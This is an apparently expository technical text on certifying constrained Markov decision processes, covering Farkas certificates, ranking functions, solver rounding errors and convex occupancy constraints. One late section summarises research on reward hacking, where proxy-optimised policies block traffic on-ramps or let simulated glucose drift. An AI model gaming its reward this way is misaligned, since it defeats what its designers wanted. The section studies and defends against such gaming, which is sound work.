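Multiplying by x(s,a) and summing over states and actions, as for the dual program, shows that Σ ρ(s) W(s) is at most the weighted total cost of any policy. If Σ ρ(s) W(s) is greater than Σ zᵢ dᵢ, every policy exceeds at least one limit. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights z and W exist whenever no policy can meet all the limits, so W and z together are a Farkas certificate.

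For the machine that always starts broken, a weight of 1 with W(broken) = 1 and W(working) = 0 satisfies the inequalities, which become 0 ≤ 0 for "slow", 0 ≤ 0.45 for "fast" and 1 ≤ 1 for "repair". The starting value is W(broken) = 1, which is above the limit of 0.9, so no policy can meet the limit.

Several requirements may each be achievable alone but impossible to meet together. Suppose the operator of a machine that starts in working order wants a reward of at least 12 with a cost of at most 0.9. Always running fast meets the reward requirement, and always running slowly meets the cost requirement. But the dual solution found earlier, with λ = 11/9, proves that no policy with a cost of at most 0.9 earns more than 11.1. In the general form above, the reward requirement is an upper limit of −12 on the cost −r, with a weight of 1, and W is −V.

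### How far a policy is from the best

The dual solution also shows how much reward a permitted policy gives up. Suppose the operator prefers a round number and runs fast with probability 0.2. A supersolution with u(working) = 0.83 and u(broken) = 1.75 proves that this policy's cost is at most 0.83, well within the limit.

A lower bound on its reward comes from the same test with the inequality reversed. Take w(working) = 11 and w(broken) = 9.9. The policy's expected immediate reward is 1.2 in the state "working", and

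1.2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 11) = 11.001 ≥ 11.

In the state "broken", 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The policy therefore earns at least 11. No permitted policy can earn more than 11.1, by the dual bound, so this one is within 0.1 of the best permitted policy. The exact gap is about 0.09. The cost check is essential because the dual bound applies only to permitted policies.

### Farkas certificates for probabilities

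Much of the work on certificates for Markov decision processes comes from probabilistic model checking, which verifies statements such as "the chance of ever reaching a failure state is at most 1%". Such statements fit the same framework. With no discounting, if entering the failure state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the process, the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, introduced certificates for four kinds of statement, namely that every policy, or some policy, reaches a given state with probability at least λ, or at most λ. A certificate for a statement about every policy has one number per state and must pass the test for every action. In the machine example, u(working) = 3.11 and u(broken) = 3.8 pass for all three actions, which proves that no policy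 costs more than 3.11. This bound holds even if the deployed policy is not the one that was checked. A certificate for a statement about some policy has one number per state-action pair and amounts to a table of visit counts.

Funke and colleagues derive certificates for claims about some policy from certificates for claims about every policy. "Some policy reaches the goal with probability below λ" is the negation of "every policy reaches it with probability at least λ". The second claim is true exactly when some vector over states satisfies a system of linear inequalities. The first is therefore true exactly when that system has no solution, and Farkas' lemma then guarantees another vector that proves it has none.

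Their visit counts satisfy inequalities instead of the flow equations. The counts may leave out visits when proving that a probability is at least λ, and may include too many when proving that it is at most λ. The same relaxation is sound for a discounted, nonnegative cost. Suppose every state's count is at least its starting probability plus its discounted arrivals. Repeated substitution then shows that the counts are at least the true ones for the extracted policy, so the total cost computed from them is an upper bound. The inequalities make it possible to round a solution without losing the proof.

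*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends the method to several objectives. One of its examples asks whether a policy can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 and meet an error with probability at most 0.2. If the answer is yes, the certificate is a table of visit counts that meets both requirements. If the answer is no, the certificate is a weight for each requirement and a vector over states, as in the machine example, where a reward of 12 was impossible. The algorithm looks for a certificate for the query and, if there is none, computes one for its negation, so every answer comes with a proof. Linear programming finds either kind of certificate in polynomial time once the model has the right form.

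Geometrically, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its results on the different objectives, and the achievable points form a convex set. If the required point lies outside this set, a line (or a plane, with more objectives) separates the two, and the weights give its direction. For the machine, every policy lies on the line where reward minus 11/9 of cost equals 10. At the required point, where reward is 12 and cost is 0.9, the same expression equals 10.9.

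Baier and colleagues also certify long-run averages, using two tables of counts. The recurrent counts are the long-run fractions of time, and the transient counts show how the process gets from its start to the states where it settles. In the two-state example of Yu and colleagues, the process must spend half its time staying in state 1 and earns a reward for staying in state 2. If it starts in state 1, the transient counts can record half the probability moving to state 2, and the recurrent counts are then half in each state. A policy that matches these counts tosses a coin at the start and either stays in state 1 forever or moves to state 2 and stays there. It meets the constraint on average over the two outcomes, but in half of all runs the process never stays in state 1.

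### Witnessing subsystems

A certificate can establish that a failure is likely without showing an engineer much about where in the model the failure arises. A witnessing subsystem is a part of the model that is enough to establish the claim. To construct one, we remove some of the states and redirect every transition into them to a dead end. If a policy in the remaining model still reaches the failure state with probability at least 0.1, some policy in the full model does too. For a delivery robot with thousands of states, the witness might be a dozen states around one staircase.

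Funke and colleagues note that such a subsystem is a poor certificate by itself, since checking its probability is as hard as checking the original model's. They connect it to the Farkas certificate for the same claim. If the certificate is a table of visit counts, the states with positive counts form a witnessing subsystem, so a table with more zeros gives a smaller subsystem. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete even for a model with no choices and no loops. In practice, researchers use mixed-integer linear programs, in which a 0-or-1 variable marks whether a state is included.

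Baier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several objectives, but only for lower bounds. If the probability of failure is at most 0.1 in a subsystem, it may still exceed 0.1 in the full model, because the missing states may add ways to fail.

### Loops that create false solutions

Without a discount, a number can satisfy all the equations and still be wrong. Suppose a robot at a door can wait or try the handle. Trying opens the door with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams it for good. The robot's best chance x of getting through satisfies

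x = max(x, 0.5),

where the x on the right is the value of waiting. The true answer is 0.5, but every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation. A claim that the robot can get through with certainty passes the test because waiting preserves whatever value x has. With a discount of 0.9 the equation becomes x = max(0.9x, 0.45), and its only solution is 0.45.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state example with the same range of solutions. The range arises from an end component, a set of states and actions within which the process can circulate forever. Any solution of such an equation is a fixed point, because applying the right-hand side to it returns the same number.

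Upper bounds on probabilities are not affected, as the proof for supersolutions shows. With γ = 1, the last term E[u(sₙ)] no longer shrinks to zero, but because u is nonnegative, we can drop the term and u(s) is still at least the cost of the first n steps for every n. For a lower bound the inequality is reversed, so we cannot drop the term. When the robot waits forever, the claimed value of 1 consists entirely of that term.

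Chatterjee and colleagues repair lower bounds with a ranking function r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. A target state may have rank 0. Any other state with a positive claimed probability needs a finite rank and an action with two properties:

- the expected next x under the action is at least x(s), so the action supports the claimed value
- at least one possible next state has a lower rank.

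Together these ensure that a policy can keep the claimed value while always having some chance of moving closer to the target. In a finite model, the process therefore cannot stay forever among states with positive claimed values without reaching the target.

The false claim x = 1 fails at the door. Trying the handle gives an expected next value of only 0.5, so only waiting supports the claim, and waiting leads back to a state of the same rank. The claim x = 0.5 passes with rank 1 because trying the handle supports it and may lead directly to the target. For the lower bound to hold for every policy, every action must have some chance of lowering the rank.

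The equation for expected cost can also have false solutions. Model checking commonly assigns an infinite cost to any run that never reaches the target. Under this convention, a robot that idles forever at no cost per step has an infinite total cost, but u = 0 satisfies its equation, u = 0 + u. Upper bounds on expected cost therefore need ranking functions as well. Infinity can also be a false solution. If each step costs 1 and ends the process with probability 0.5, the expected cost is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation u = 1 + 0.5u. For a certificate to claim an infinite cost, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a different kind of ranking, which proves that the process can miss the target.

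They proved all these tests sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated a certificate checker from the verified theory. Users still have to trust the code that builds the model from its description and reads the files, because that code is not verified. The original Farkas certificates assumed models without end components, which usually meant first collapsing each end component into a single state. With a ranking function, checking no longer requires that step.

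### Requirements on infinite runs

Some requirements concern what happens again and again. For example, a server must keep answering requests, or a robot must always eventually return to its charger. Such a requirement is an ω-regular property if a finite automaton can track it. In a finite model, the process eventually settles into an end component with probability 1, so whether the property holds depends on which end component the process reaches and how it moves within it.

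Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, certify each step of this reasoning. They first combine the model with automata that track the properties. To prove that a set of states is an end component, they pick one state as a hub and number the others twice. One numbering shows that every state can reach the hub without leaving the set, and the other shows that the hub can reach every state. A ranking function on the collapsed model shows that no larger end components exist. They then use the Farkas certificates for several objectives to certify the remaining claim, which is about the probability of reaching suitable end components.

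These certificates grow linearly with the size of the combined model when the number of objectives is fixed, but they can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. The hard part is proving that no end component satisfies all of a given set of properties. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so such proofs are unlikely to be short in general.

### One certificate for many policies

A single supersolution can cover a family of policies. The values u(working) = 0.9 and u(broken) = 1.81 pass the test for every probability of running fast up to 20/91. The operator may change the probability within this range from step to step, or base it on the machine's history, because the proof applies the inequality to one step at a time.

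*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) uses certificates in this way for stochastic games, where an opponent controls some of the moves. The certificate proves that the system stays in a safe region with at least a given probability, whatever the opponent does. A controller can then choose any actions that satisfy the inequalities, and change them when new information arrives. For requirements on infinite runs, the method adds rules about which actions the controller must never take, may take only finitely often or must keep taking. For example, a robot must keep returning to maintain a factory's machines but may enter a radiation area only finitely often.

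These local rules exclude some acceptable policies, because the effect of one decision on the overall probability depends on later decisions. In the machine example, the policy that runs fast for the first two working steps and slowly afterwards is within the limit, but the certificate above excludes it because the policy runs fast with probability 1 at those two steps. Certifying it would require adding the number of fast steps already taken to the state and giving each new state its own u.

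## How large a model can be certified in practice?

A certificate has at least one number per state, so the work of producing and checking it grows with the model. Chatterjee and colleagues added certificate generation to Storm, an established probabilistic model checker, and measured that work on several hundred benchmark problems. For models with up to 100,000 states, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute. Above ten million states, it usually ran out of time. Each problem is to find an optimal probability or expected total, without discounting or cost limits, so the figures are only a rough guide to constrained problems.

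### Exact and approximate solvers

One of the two algorithms Storm used, policy iteration, starts from any policy and finds its values by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches each state to the best action under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Chatterjee and colleagues ran it in exact arithmetic, which stores every number as a fraction. The final values satisfy the optimality equations exactly, so they already form a certificate, apart from the ranking functions that some claims need. However, the fractions can become very long. For example, multiplying 50 fractions with denominator 91 can give a denominator of 98 digits.

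Interval iteration approaches the answer from both sides. Suppose that at each step a robot gets through a door with probability 0.1, breaks down with probability 0.1 and otherwise tries again. Its chance x of eventually getting through satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.8x, so x = 0.5. Interval iteration starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 and repeatedly substitutes each into the right-hand side. The lower bounds begin 0, 0.1, 0.18, and the upper bounds begin 1, 0.9, 0.82. The gap shrinks by a fifth at each step and falls below one in a million after 62 steps. In exact arithmetic, every upper bound is a valid certificate because it is at least as large as the right-hand side computed from it.

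Ordinary value iteration computes only one of these sequences and stops when the numbers barely change. Suppose that at each step the robot has a one in ten million chance of getting through and the same chance of breaking down. The true answer is still 0.5, but the first iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001. If the tolerance is one in a million, the algorithm stops there. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues report in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026) that model checkers used this kind of stopping rule for years.

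### How rounding breaks a proof

Most software calculates with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and cannot store most fractions exactly, including 0.1. Chatterjee and colleagues ran interval iteration in floating point and then tested the resulting certificates in exact arithmetic. The upper and lower bounds had to agree to within one part in a million. Each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. The published version of the paper, *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), gives the counts:

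| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| with safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| with smoothing of 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| with safe rounding and smoothing of 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Every row adds up to 447 problems, but the text describes 366 from a standard collection and 71 others, which makes 437. The 71 may be a mistake for 81.

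With ordinary rounding, more than half of the certificates were invalid. A certificate can be invalid even when its bound is correct, because the two sides of each inequality are almost equal near the end of the iteration, and a tiny rounding error can reverse the inequality.

Safe rounding rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so rounding errors cannot push a bound past the true value. But rounding up one state's value can still break the inequality at another state, just as raising u(broken) alone invalidated the machine's certificate. Storm also rounds the model's probabilities before iterating, so the bounds are for a slightly different model from the one the checker reads.

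Smoothing moves each value only part of the way toward its update. A smoothing of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new one. In ordinary iteration, a state's value may stay the same for a step, so its inequality holds with equality and leaves no room for rounding error. Smoothing eventually makes every value move at every step, which gives each inequality some slack but slows convergence.

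Exact policy iteration and interval iteration (the last method in the table) together certified 396 of the 447 problems, or 89%. The counts imply that 58 of these were certified only by policy iteration and 45 only by interval iteration, so it is useful to have both. Producing a certificate usually less than doubled the running time of exact policy iteration, and multiplied that of interval iteration by about 1.5 to 4.

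### Checking the checker, or verifying the solver

The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues generated from their Isabelle/HOL proofs also uses exact arithmetic. It took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, with much of that time spent reading files. Producing and checking a certificate took roughly twice as long as running exact policy iteration alone, and caused some additional problems to exceed the time or memory limit. Their public *Artifact* (2025) contains the checker and its proofs, so others can rerun both.

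A mistake in the unverified code that builds the model and reads the files could still produce a valid certificate for the wrong model. But while adding certificates to Storm, Chatterjee and colleagues used them to find and fix bugs in their own implementation.

Another approach is to verify the solver itself. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, from its mathematical definition down to low-level code with safe rounding. They built this code into another model checker, mcsta, and found its speed competitive with leading tools. Earlier verified solvers used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete.

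Kohlen and colleagues give two examples of why such proofs are worth the effort. The published pseudocode for one supposedly sound algorithm has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and the previous version of interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta diverges on some inputs. A verified solver avoids such faults without a separate certificate, but the proof covers only one algorithm and, in this case, only the probabilities of reaching a target. A certificate checker can accept results from any solver, which suits constrained problems better because they are usually solved with general linear programming software.

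### Linear programming against its rivals

Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee for these undiscounted problems. It takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice it was usually slower. Hartmanns and colleagues compared solvers on 80 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
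|---|---|---|---|
| value iteration in Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, in Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| HiGHS, the fastest open-source one, in mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| SoPlex with exact arithmetic, in Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Storm's version of interval iteration solved 77 of the problems and made no errors. Exact policy iteration solved 50 when it split the model into parts and solved them in order. But the ranking depends on the problems. On 200 numerically difficult models from a system for monitoring risk during operation, linear programming and policy iteration clearly beat value iteration, which gave many wrong answers.

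Value iteration and policy iteration are harder to apply under a cost limit, because they normally look for one fixed action per state, while the best permitted policy may have to randomize. With a single limit, one can still use them by fixing a multiplier λ, solving the ordinary problem with reward r − λc, and adjusting λ until the resulting policies lie on either side of the limit. A weighted average of their visit counts then gives a policy whose cost equals the limit. Several limits require a search over several multipliers at once, which makes linear programming more attractive. Certifying that an existing policy meets its limit requires neither approach, since its costs can be found by solving a set of linear equations.

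### A wrong answer on a model with about 40 states

Floating-point linear programming solvers accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a set tolerance, which is one millionth by default in Gurobi. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of small models in which violations this small can make the answer badly wrong.

In these models, a player starts between two rows of n states, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. The first move takes the player into either row with equal probability. Within a row, each move advances the player with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends them back to the start. The player can also jump straight to the end of the game and win with probability 0.5. The best strategy is to jump just before the losing end and keep moving everywhere else, which wins with probability 2/3. Gurobi returns the correct probability for n up to 18, but from n =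 19, when the model has about 40 states, it returns approximately 1/2.

A short calculation shows why the solver fails. Suppose the start has a value of 1/2, every state in the losing row except its end has the same value, and the values in the winning row rise gradually toward 1. These values satisfy every constraint except the one for moving on from the start, which they violate by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. At n = 18 the violation is about 0.0000019, which is above the tolerance, but at n = 19 it is about 0.00000095, which is below it, so the solver can accept the false solution. The same formula gives the exact n at which both Gurobi and HiGHS fail for each of the six tolerances that Hartmanns and colleagues tried.

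Tightening the tolerance to one in a billion removed all the wrong answers on the 80 benchmark problems, but the small model still fails at n = 29. An exact checker has no tolerance, so it would reject the false solution at any size.

Policy iteration can fail in a similar way when it computes values only approximately. In an example from Hartmanns and colleagues, a small error in the computed values hides an improvement, so the algorithm settles on a policy that succeeds with probability 0.1 even though another succeeds with probability 0.5.

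### Turning approximate solutions into certificates

First-order solvers, such as Google's PDLP, are designed for very large linear programs. They find an approximate solution by repeatedly multiplying by the constraint matrix, which graphics processors do quickly, and they avoid factorizing large matrices. Hartmanns and colleagues tested only simplex and interior-point solvers, so their comparison does not show how well first-order methods would do on these models.

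In a discounted problem, the shift by ε/(1−γ) that repairs a failed supersolution also repairs approximate dual values. For an error of ε = 0.0001, the shift raises the upper bound on reward by 0.001 when γ = 0.9 and by 0.1 when γ = 0.999.

When visit counts are approximate, they can meet the cost limit while the policy extracted from them exceeds it. Suppose a solver returns x(fast) = 2.001, x(slow) = 7.099 and x(repair) = 0.9 for the machine. These numbers put the cost exactly at the limit of 0.9, but they violate the flow constraints slightly, and the extracted policy has a true cost of 0.9004. One remedy is to solve the problem with a limit of 0.899 and then certify the extracted policy against the original limit. With a multiplier of 11/9, this margin of 0.001 reduces the reward by about 0.0012.

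Neither remedy is reliable without a discount factor, because adding a constant to every value raises both sides of most inequalities equally. In the 40-state model, a violation below one in a million can accompany an error of 1/6 in the answer. It is safer to use the approximate solution as the starting point for an exact one. Hartmanns and colleagues found that exact policy iteration solved significantly more problems when value iteration supplied its first policy. SoPlex's exact mode also begins with floating-point arithmetic, but it crashed on numerically difficult models.

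### Several objectives

Baier and colleagues implemented their linear programming certificates for queries with several objectives as a proof of concept and tested them on several case studies. Such queries can make the model much larger before the solver starts. If a policy must reach several targets with given probabilities, its best action may depend on which ones it has already reached, so the state has to include that record. Five targets have 32 possible records, which could turn 100,000 states into 3.2 million. A limit on discounted cost, by contrast, adds one inequality and no new states.

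### Why explicit lists run out

All these methods list every state of the model. The exact linear program over values has one unknown per state (*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, 2011). A state is often a combination of separate facts, and n yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ possible states.

If a warehouse robot's state records only which shelves are full, each added shelf doubles the number of states. With 17 shelves there are 131,072 states, and Storm usually needed a minute or less for models of about that size. With 24 shelves there are 16.8 million, beyond the size at which Storm usually ran out of time. At 40 shelves, storing one eight-byte number per state would take almost nine terabytes, and at 100 shelves there would be about 10³⁰ states. A computer ten times faster, with ten times the memory, could handle only three more shelves.

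Merging states that behave identically can shorten the list, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that on almost all of their 80 problems, finding those states took more time than merging them saved. A simpler test for states that can be skipped significantly sped up many of the problems. Chatterjee and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their certificates to symbolic methods, which represent many states at once, and to methods that explore only part of the model. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) verified a solver for models described by separate variables, but the solver approximates the value function.

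## Which constraints can an occupancy measure express, and which can it not?

The size of the model also depends on what the operator wants to verify. A limit on expected cost does not require a larger model, but a limit on the number of repairs in any single run does, because the state must include the number of repairs so far. No condition on x can express a requirement if two policies have the same visit counts and only one of them meets the requirement.

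### Policies with identical visit counts

The earlier policy, which chooses at random at the start between "always fast" (with probability 0.29) and "always slow", has the same visit counts as the machine's best permitted policy, so it also meets the limit. But if an operator with 100 machines makes this choice separately for each, about 29 will run fast forever, each with an expected cost of 3.10, while the other 71 or so will never break.

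The chance of ever needing a repair differs too. Suppose again that discounting means a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. Under "always fast", the chance q of at least one repair satisfies q = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5q), so q is about 0.82. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of at least one repair | Most repairs possible in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
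| fast with probability 0.22 at each working step | 0.90 | 0.50 | no limit |
| one choice at the start, "always fast" or "always slow" | 0.90 | 0.24 | no limit |
| fast until the first repair, slow afterwards | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |

The policy in the last row earns 11.0, which is 0.1 less than the best permitted policy. It has the lowest expected cost and the highest chance of a repair, but no run needs more than one. Which of the three policies is safest depends on which risk worries the operator. The linear program cannot distinguish the first two.

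*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and defines occupancy measures separately from trajectory lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole runs. An occupancy measure is what remains of a lottery after averaging over the runs. Common requirements then sort as follows:

| Requirement | Form | Change to the model |
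|---|---|---|
| limits on expected cost or on time in a region | linear in x | none |
| enough variety of states, closeness to a reference behavior | convex in x | none |
| limits on the chance of reaching a set, temporal logic, budgets within a run | not a function of x | add memory to the state or alter the transitions, then linear |
| a cost limit after every possible history | not a function of x | replace x with sets of achievable values |

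### Linear constraints

Time spent in a region can be written as an expected cost. If c(s,a) = 1 for every state in the region and 0 elsewhere, the cost is the expected discounted number of steps spent there. If the machine may be broken for at most 5% of its discounted time, the constraint is x(repair) ≤ 0.5, because the counts sum to 10.

Occupancy measures can also express limits on ratios. Suppose the operator wants at most a tenth of working steps to be fast. Multiplying out the fraction gives 0.9 x(fast) − 0.1 x(slow) ≤ 0, which is an ordinary cost limit of 0 where each fast step costs 0.9 and each slow step costs −0.1. A density limit, which caps the time spent in each state, takes one inequality per state. All the certificates for expected costs apply to these constraints unchanged.

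### Convex constraints and their tangents

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives several nonlinear requirements for finite, known models. One keeps the visit counts within a distance ε of an expert's. The problem is still a linear program if distance means the sum of the absolute differences or the largest absolute difference, but Euclidean distance requires a more general solver. Another requirement limits the worst-case extra cost when the true cost function is known only to lie in some convex set.

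They also include a constraint on entropy, which measures how evenly the process spreads its time and is highest when all the normalized counts are equal. A lower limit on entropy gives a convex set. An upper limit does not, because averaging two concentrated distributions can produce a spread-out one. (Their formula has the inequality reversed, and so describes the policies with low entropy.)

A tangent turns a convex constraint into linear ones. If g is convex and differentiable, its graph lies on or above its tangent at any point y:

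g(x) ≥ g(y) + Σ g′(s,a) (x(s,a) − y(s,a)),

where g′(s,a) is the slope of g at y in the direction of x(s,a). Every x with g(x) ≤ b therefore also satisfies

Σ g′(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ b − g(y) + Σ g′(s,a) y(s,a).

This is a cost limit with g′ as the cost. It permits every x that the original constraint permits, and may also permit some that the original forbids.

Suppose the operator wants the machine's counts to stay close to those of "always slow", with a squared distance of at most 3.305. For this machine, the squared distance is 3.305 x(fast)², so the constraint is equivalent to x(fast) ≤ 1. The tangent at the earlier optimum, x(fast) = 2, has slopes of 4 for fast, −5.8 for slow and 1.8 for repair. Adding this tangent to the linear program as a constraint lowers the optimum to x(fast) = 1.25. A second tangent, taken at this new optimum, lowers it to 1.025, and a third lowers it to 1.0003.

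After each round, the dual solution gives an upper bound on the reward of every policy that meets the curved constraint. The bounds are 10.69, 10.56 and 10.55, and the true optimum is 10.55. If the tangent constraints and the flow constraints together have no solution, a Farkas certificate for that linear system proves that the original problem has none either.

To certify that a particular policy meets the curved constraint, we can use the policy's visit counts. A supersolution for a tangent's cost is not enough, because the tangent bounds g from below and so gives no upper bound on g. The checker confirms that the counts satisfy the flow constraints and match the policy, then evaluates g. For entropy, it must also bound some logarithms, because exact fractions cannot represent them.

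### Convex reinforcement learning

The same idea lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms handle nonlinear objectives. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) look for a policy that covers the state space as evenly as possible when there is no reward. They measure evenness by entropy, which is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, for the same reason that the permitted policies in the stairs example did not form a convex set.

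Hazan and colleagues' algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state, sets the reward to the slope of the entropy at that point, and finds a good policy for this reward. The slope is −log d(s) − 1, where d(s) is the normalized visit count, so rarely visited states have high rewards. The algorithm then adds the new policy to a mixture with a small weight and repeats. Since the slope is infinite at states with no visits, they add a small constant inside the logarithm. For 100 states and an error of 0.1, their worst-case guarantee requires about 25 million rounds. A convex solver is a better choice when the model is small and known.

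The algorithm returns the mixture, which the extraction formula can turn into a single memoryless policy.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this into a game. A suitable convex function equals the highest of its tangents at every point. One player picks a tangent, which acts as a cost function, and the other picks a policy to keep that cost low. If both players use suitable learning algorithms, the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds. Imitating an expert, exploration and constrained problems are all special cases. The constraints can be convex, since their tangents and multipliers combine with the objective into a single cost per state-action pair.

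Zahavy and colleagues point out that a single fixed reward is generally not enough, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for it, whereas maximizing entropy may require a randomized policy.

The game also yields a certificate of near-optimality when the aim is to minimize a convex function f. Any tangent lies on or below f, so the tangent's smallest value over all policies is a lower bound on the best f, and finding it means solving an ordinary Markov decision problem. Zahavy and colleagues instead use the tangent's value at the average policy as the lower bound, but this value can exceed the best f. For example, if f is linear, the tangent is f itself, so its value at the average policy is that policy's own score.

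### A limit on reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a convex function of the occupancy measure to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward function its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. In one test, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. The designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

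Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy whose behavior is acceptable, such as a model of human driving. They assume that the written reward, or proxy, correlates with the true reward (r > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

Their theorem uses the χ² divergence between the two policies' normalized occupancy measures μ and μ₀, where μ₀ belongs to the base policy:

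χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1.

It is zero when the two are equal, and grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G′ the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) [ G′ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

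With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is instead 0.5 and the divergence is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base.

The divergence is finite only if the base policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes. If the machine's base policy is "always slow", any policy that ever runs fast has an infinite divergence. With the best permitted policy as the base, "always fast" has a divergence of about 2.45.

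In a finite, known model, a checker could compute both G′ and χ² from visit counts. The true reward then affects the sign of the bound only through r, so a lower bound on r is enough to prove an improvement. People could estimate r by scoring a sample of the base policy's steps. However, Laidlaw and colleagues note that optimizing the bound may not raise it above zero.

Language model training currently uses a different penalty, which compares action probabilities in each state using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and does not account for which states the policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step was close to it by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs.

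They compared the penalties in four simulated environments with long runs. The scores are median true rewards over five training runs:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
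| tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty beat the action penalty in all four environments, by a wide margin for glucose and a small one for traffic. In the pandemic simulation, it recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. Each penalized score uses the best of several penalty strengths. Designers who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way, although the occupancy penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. For a language model that gives a single response, comparing policies by occupancy is equivalent to comparing them by action. In that setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

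These experiments support the method rather than certify any policy, since a neural network estimated the divergence.

### One run instead of the average

A convex constraint on x applies to the average over all runs, and individual runs can differ widely from that average. Suppose a cleaning robot should divide its time evenly between two rooms. A policy that picks a room by coin toss at the start and stays there forever splits its time evenly on average, but every run leaves the other room unvisited.

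Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study this gap. Let D be the fractions of time that a single run spends in each state. Averaging D over runs gives the policy's state distribution d. For a linear function, the average of its values on single runs equals its value at d. For a convex function F, Jensen's inequality gives

F(d) ≤ average of F(D),

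so a policy can satisfy F(d) ≤ b while a typical run violates the limit.

Mutti and colleagues classify linear constraints as free of this problem. That is correct for expected cost, but the actual cost of a run can still exceed the limit, as with the machine.

They also bound the loss from optimizing F(d) instead of the average of F over n runs. The bound is 4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n) for S states, T steps per run, a failure probability δ and a function F whose slope is at most L. It shrinks like 1/√n but is very loose. With three states, ten steps and δ = 0.05, it is about 253L for a single run, although F cannot vary by more than 2L. It takes about 16,000 runs for the bound to fall below 2L.

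The small examples are better evidence that the gap matters. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the policy that is best on average randomizes, and some of its runs cover the states unevenly, whereas a deterministic policy with memory covers them evenly every time.

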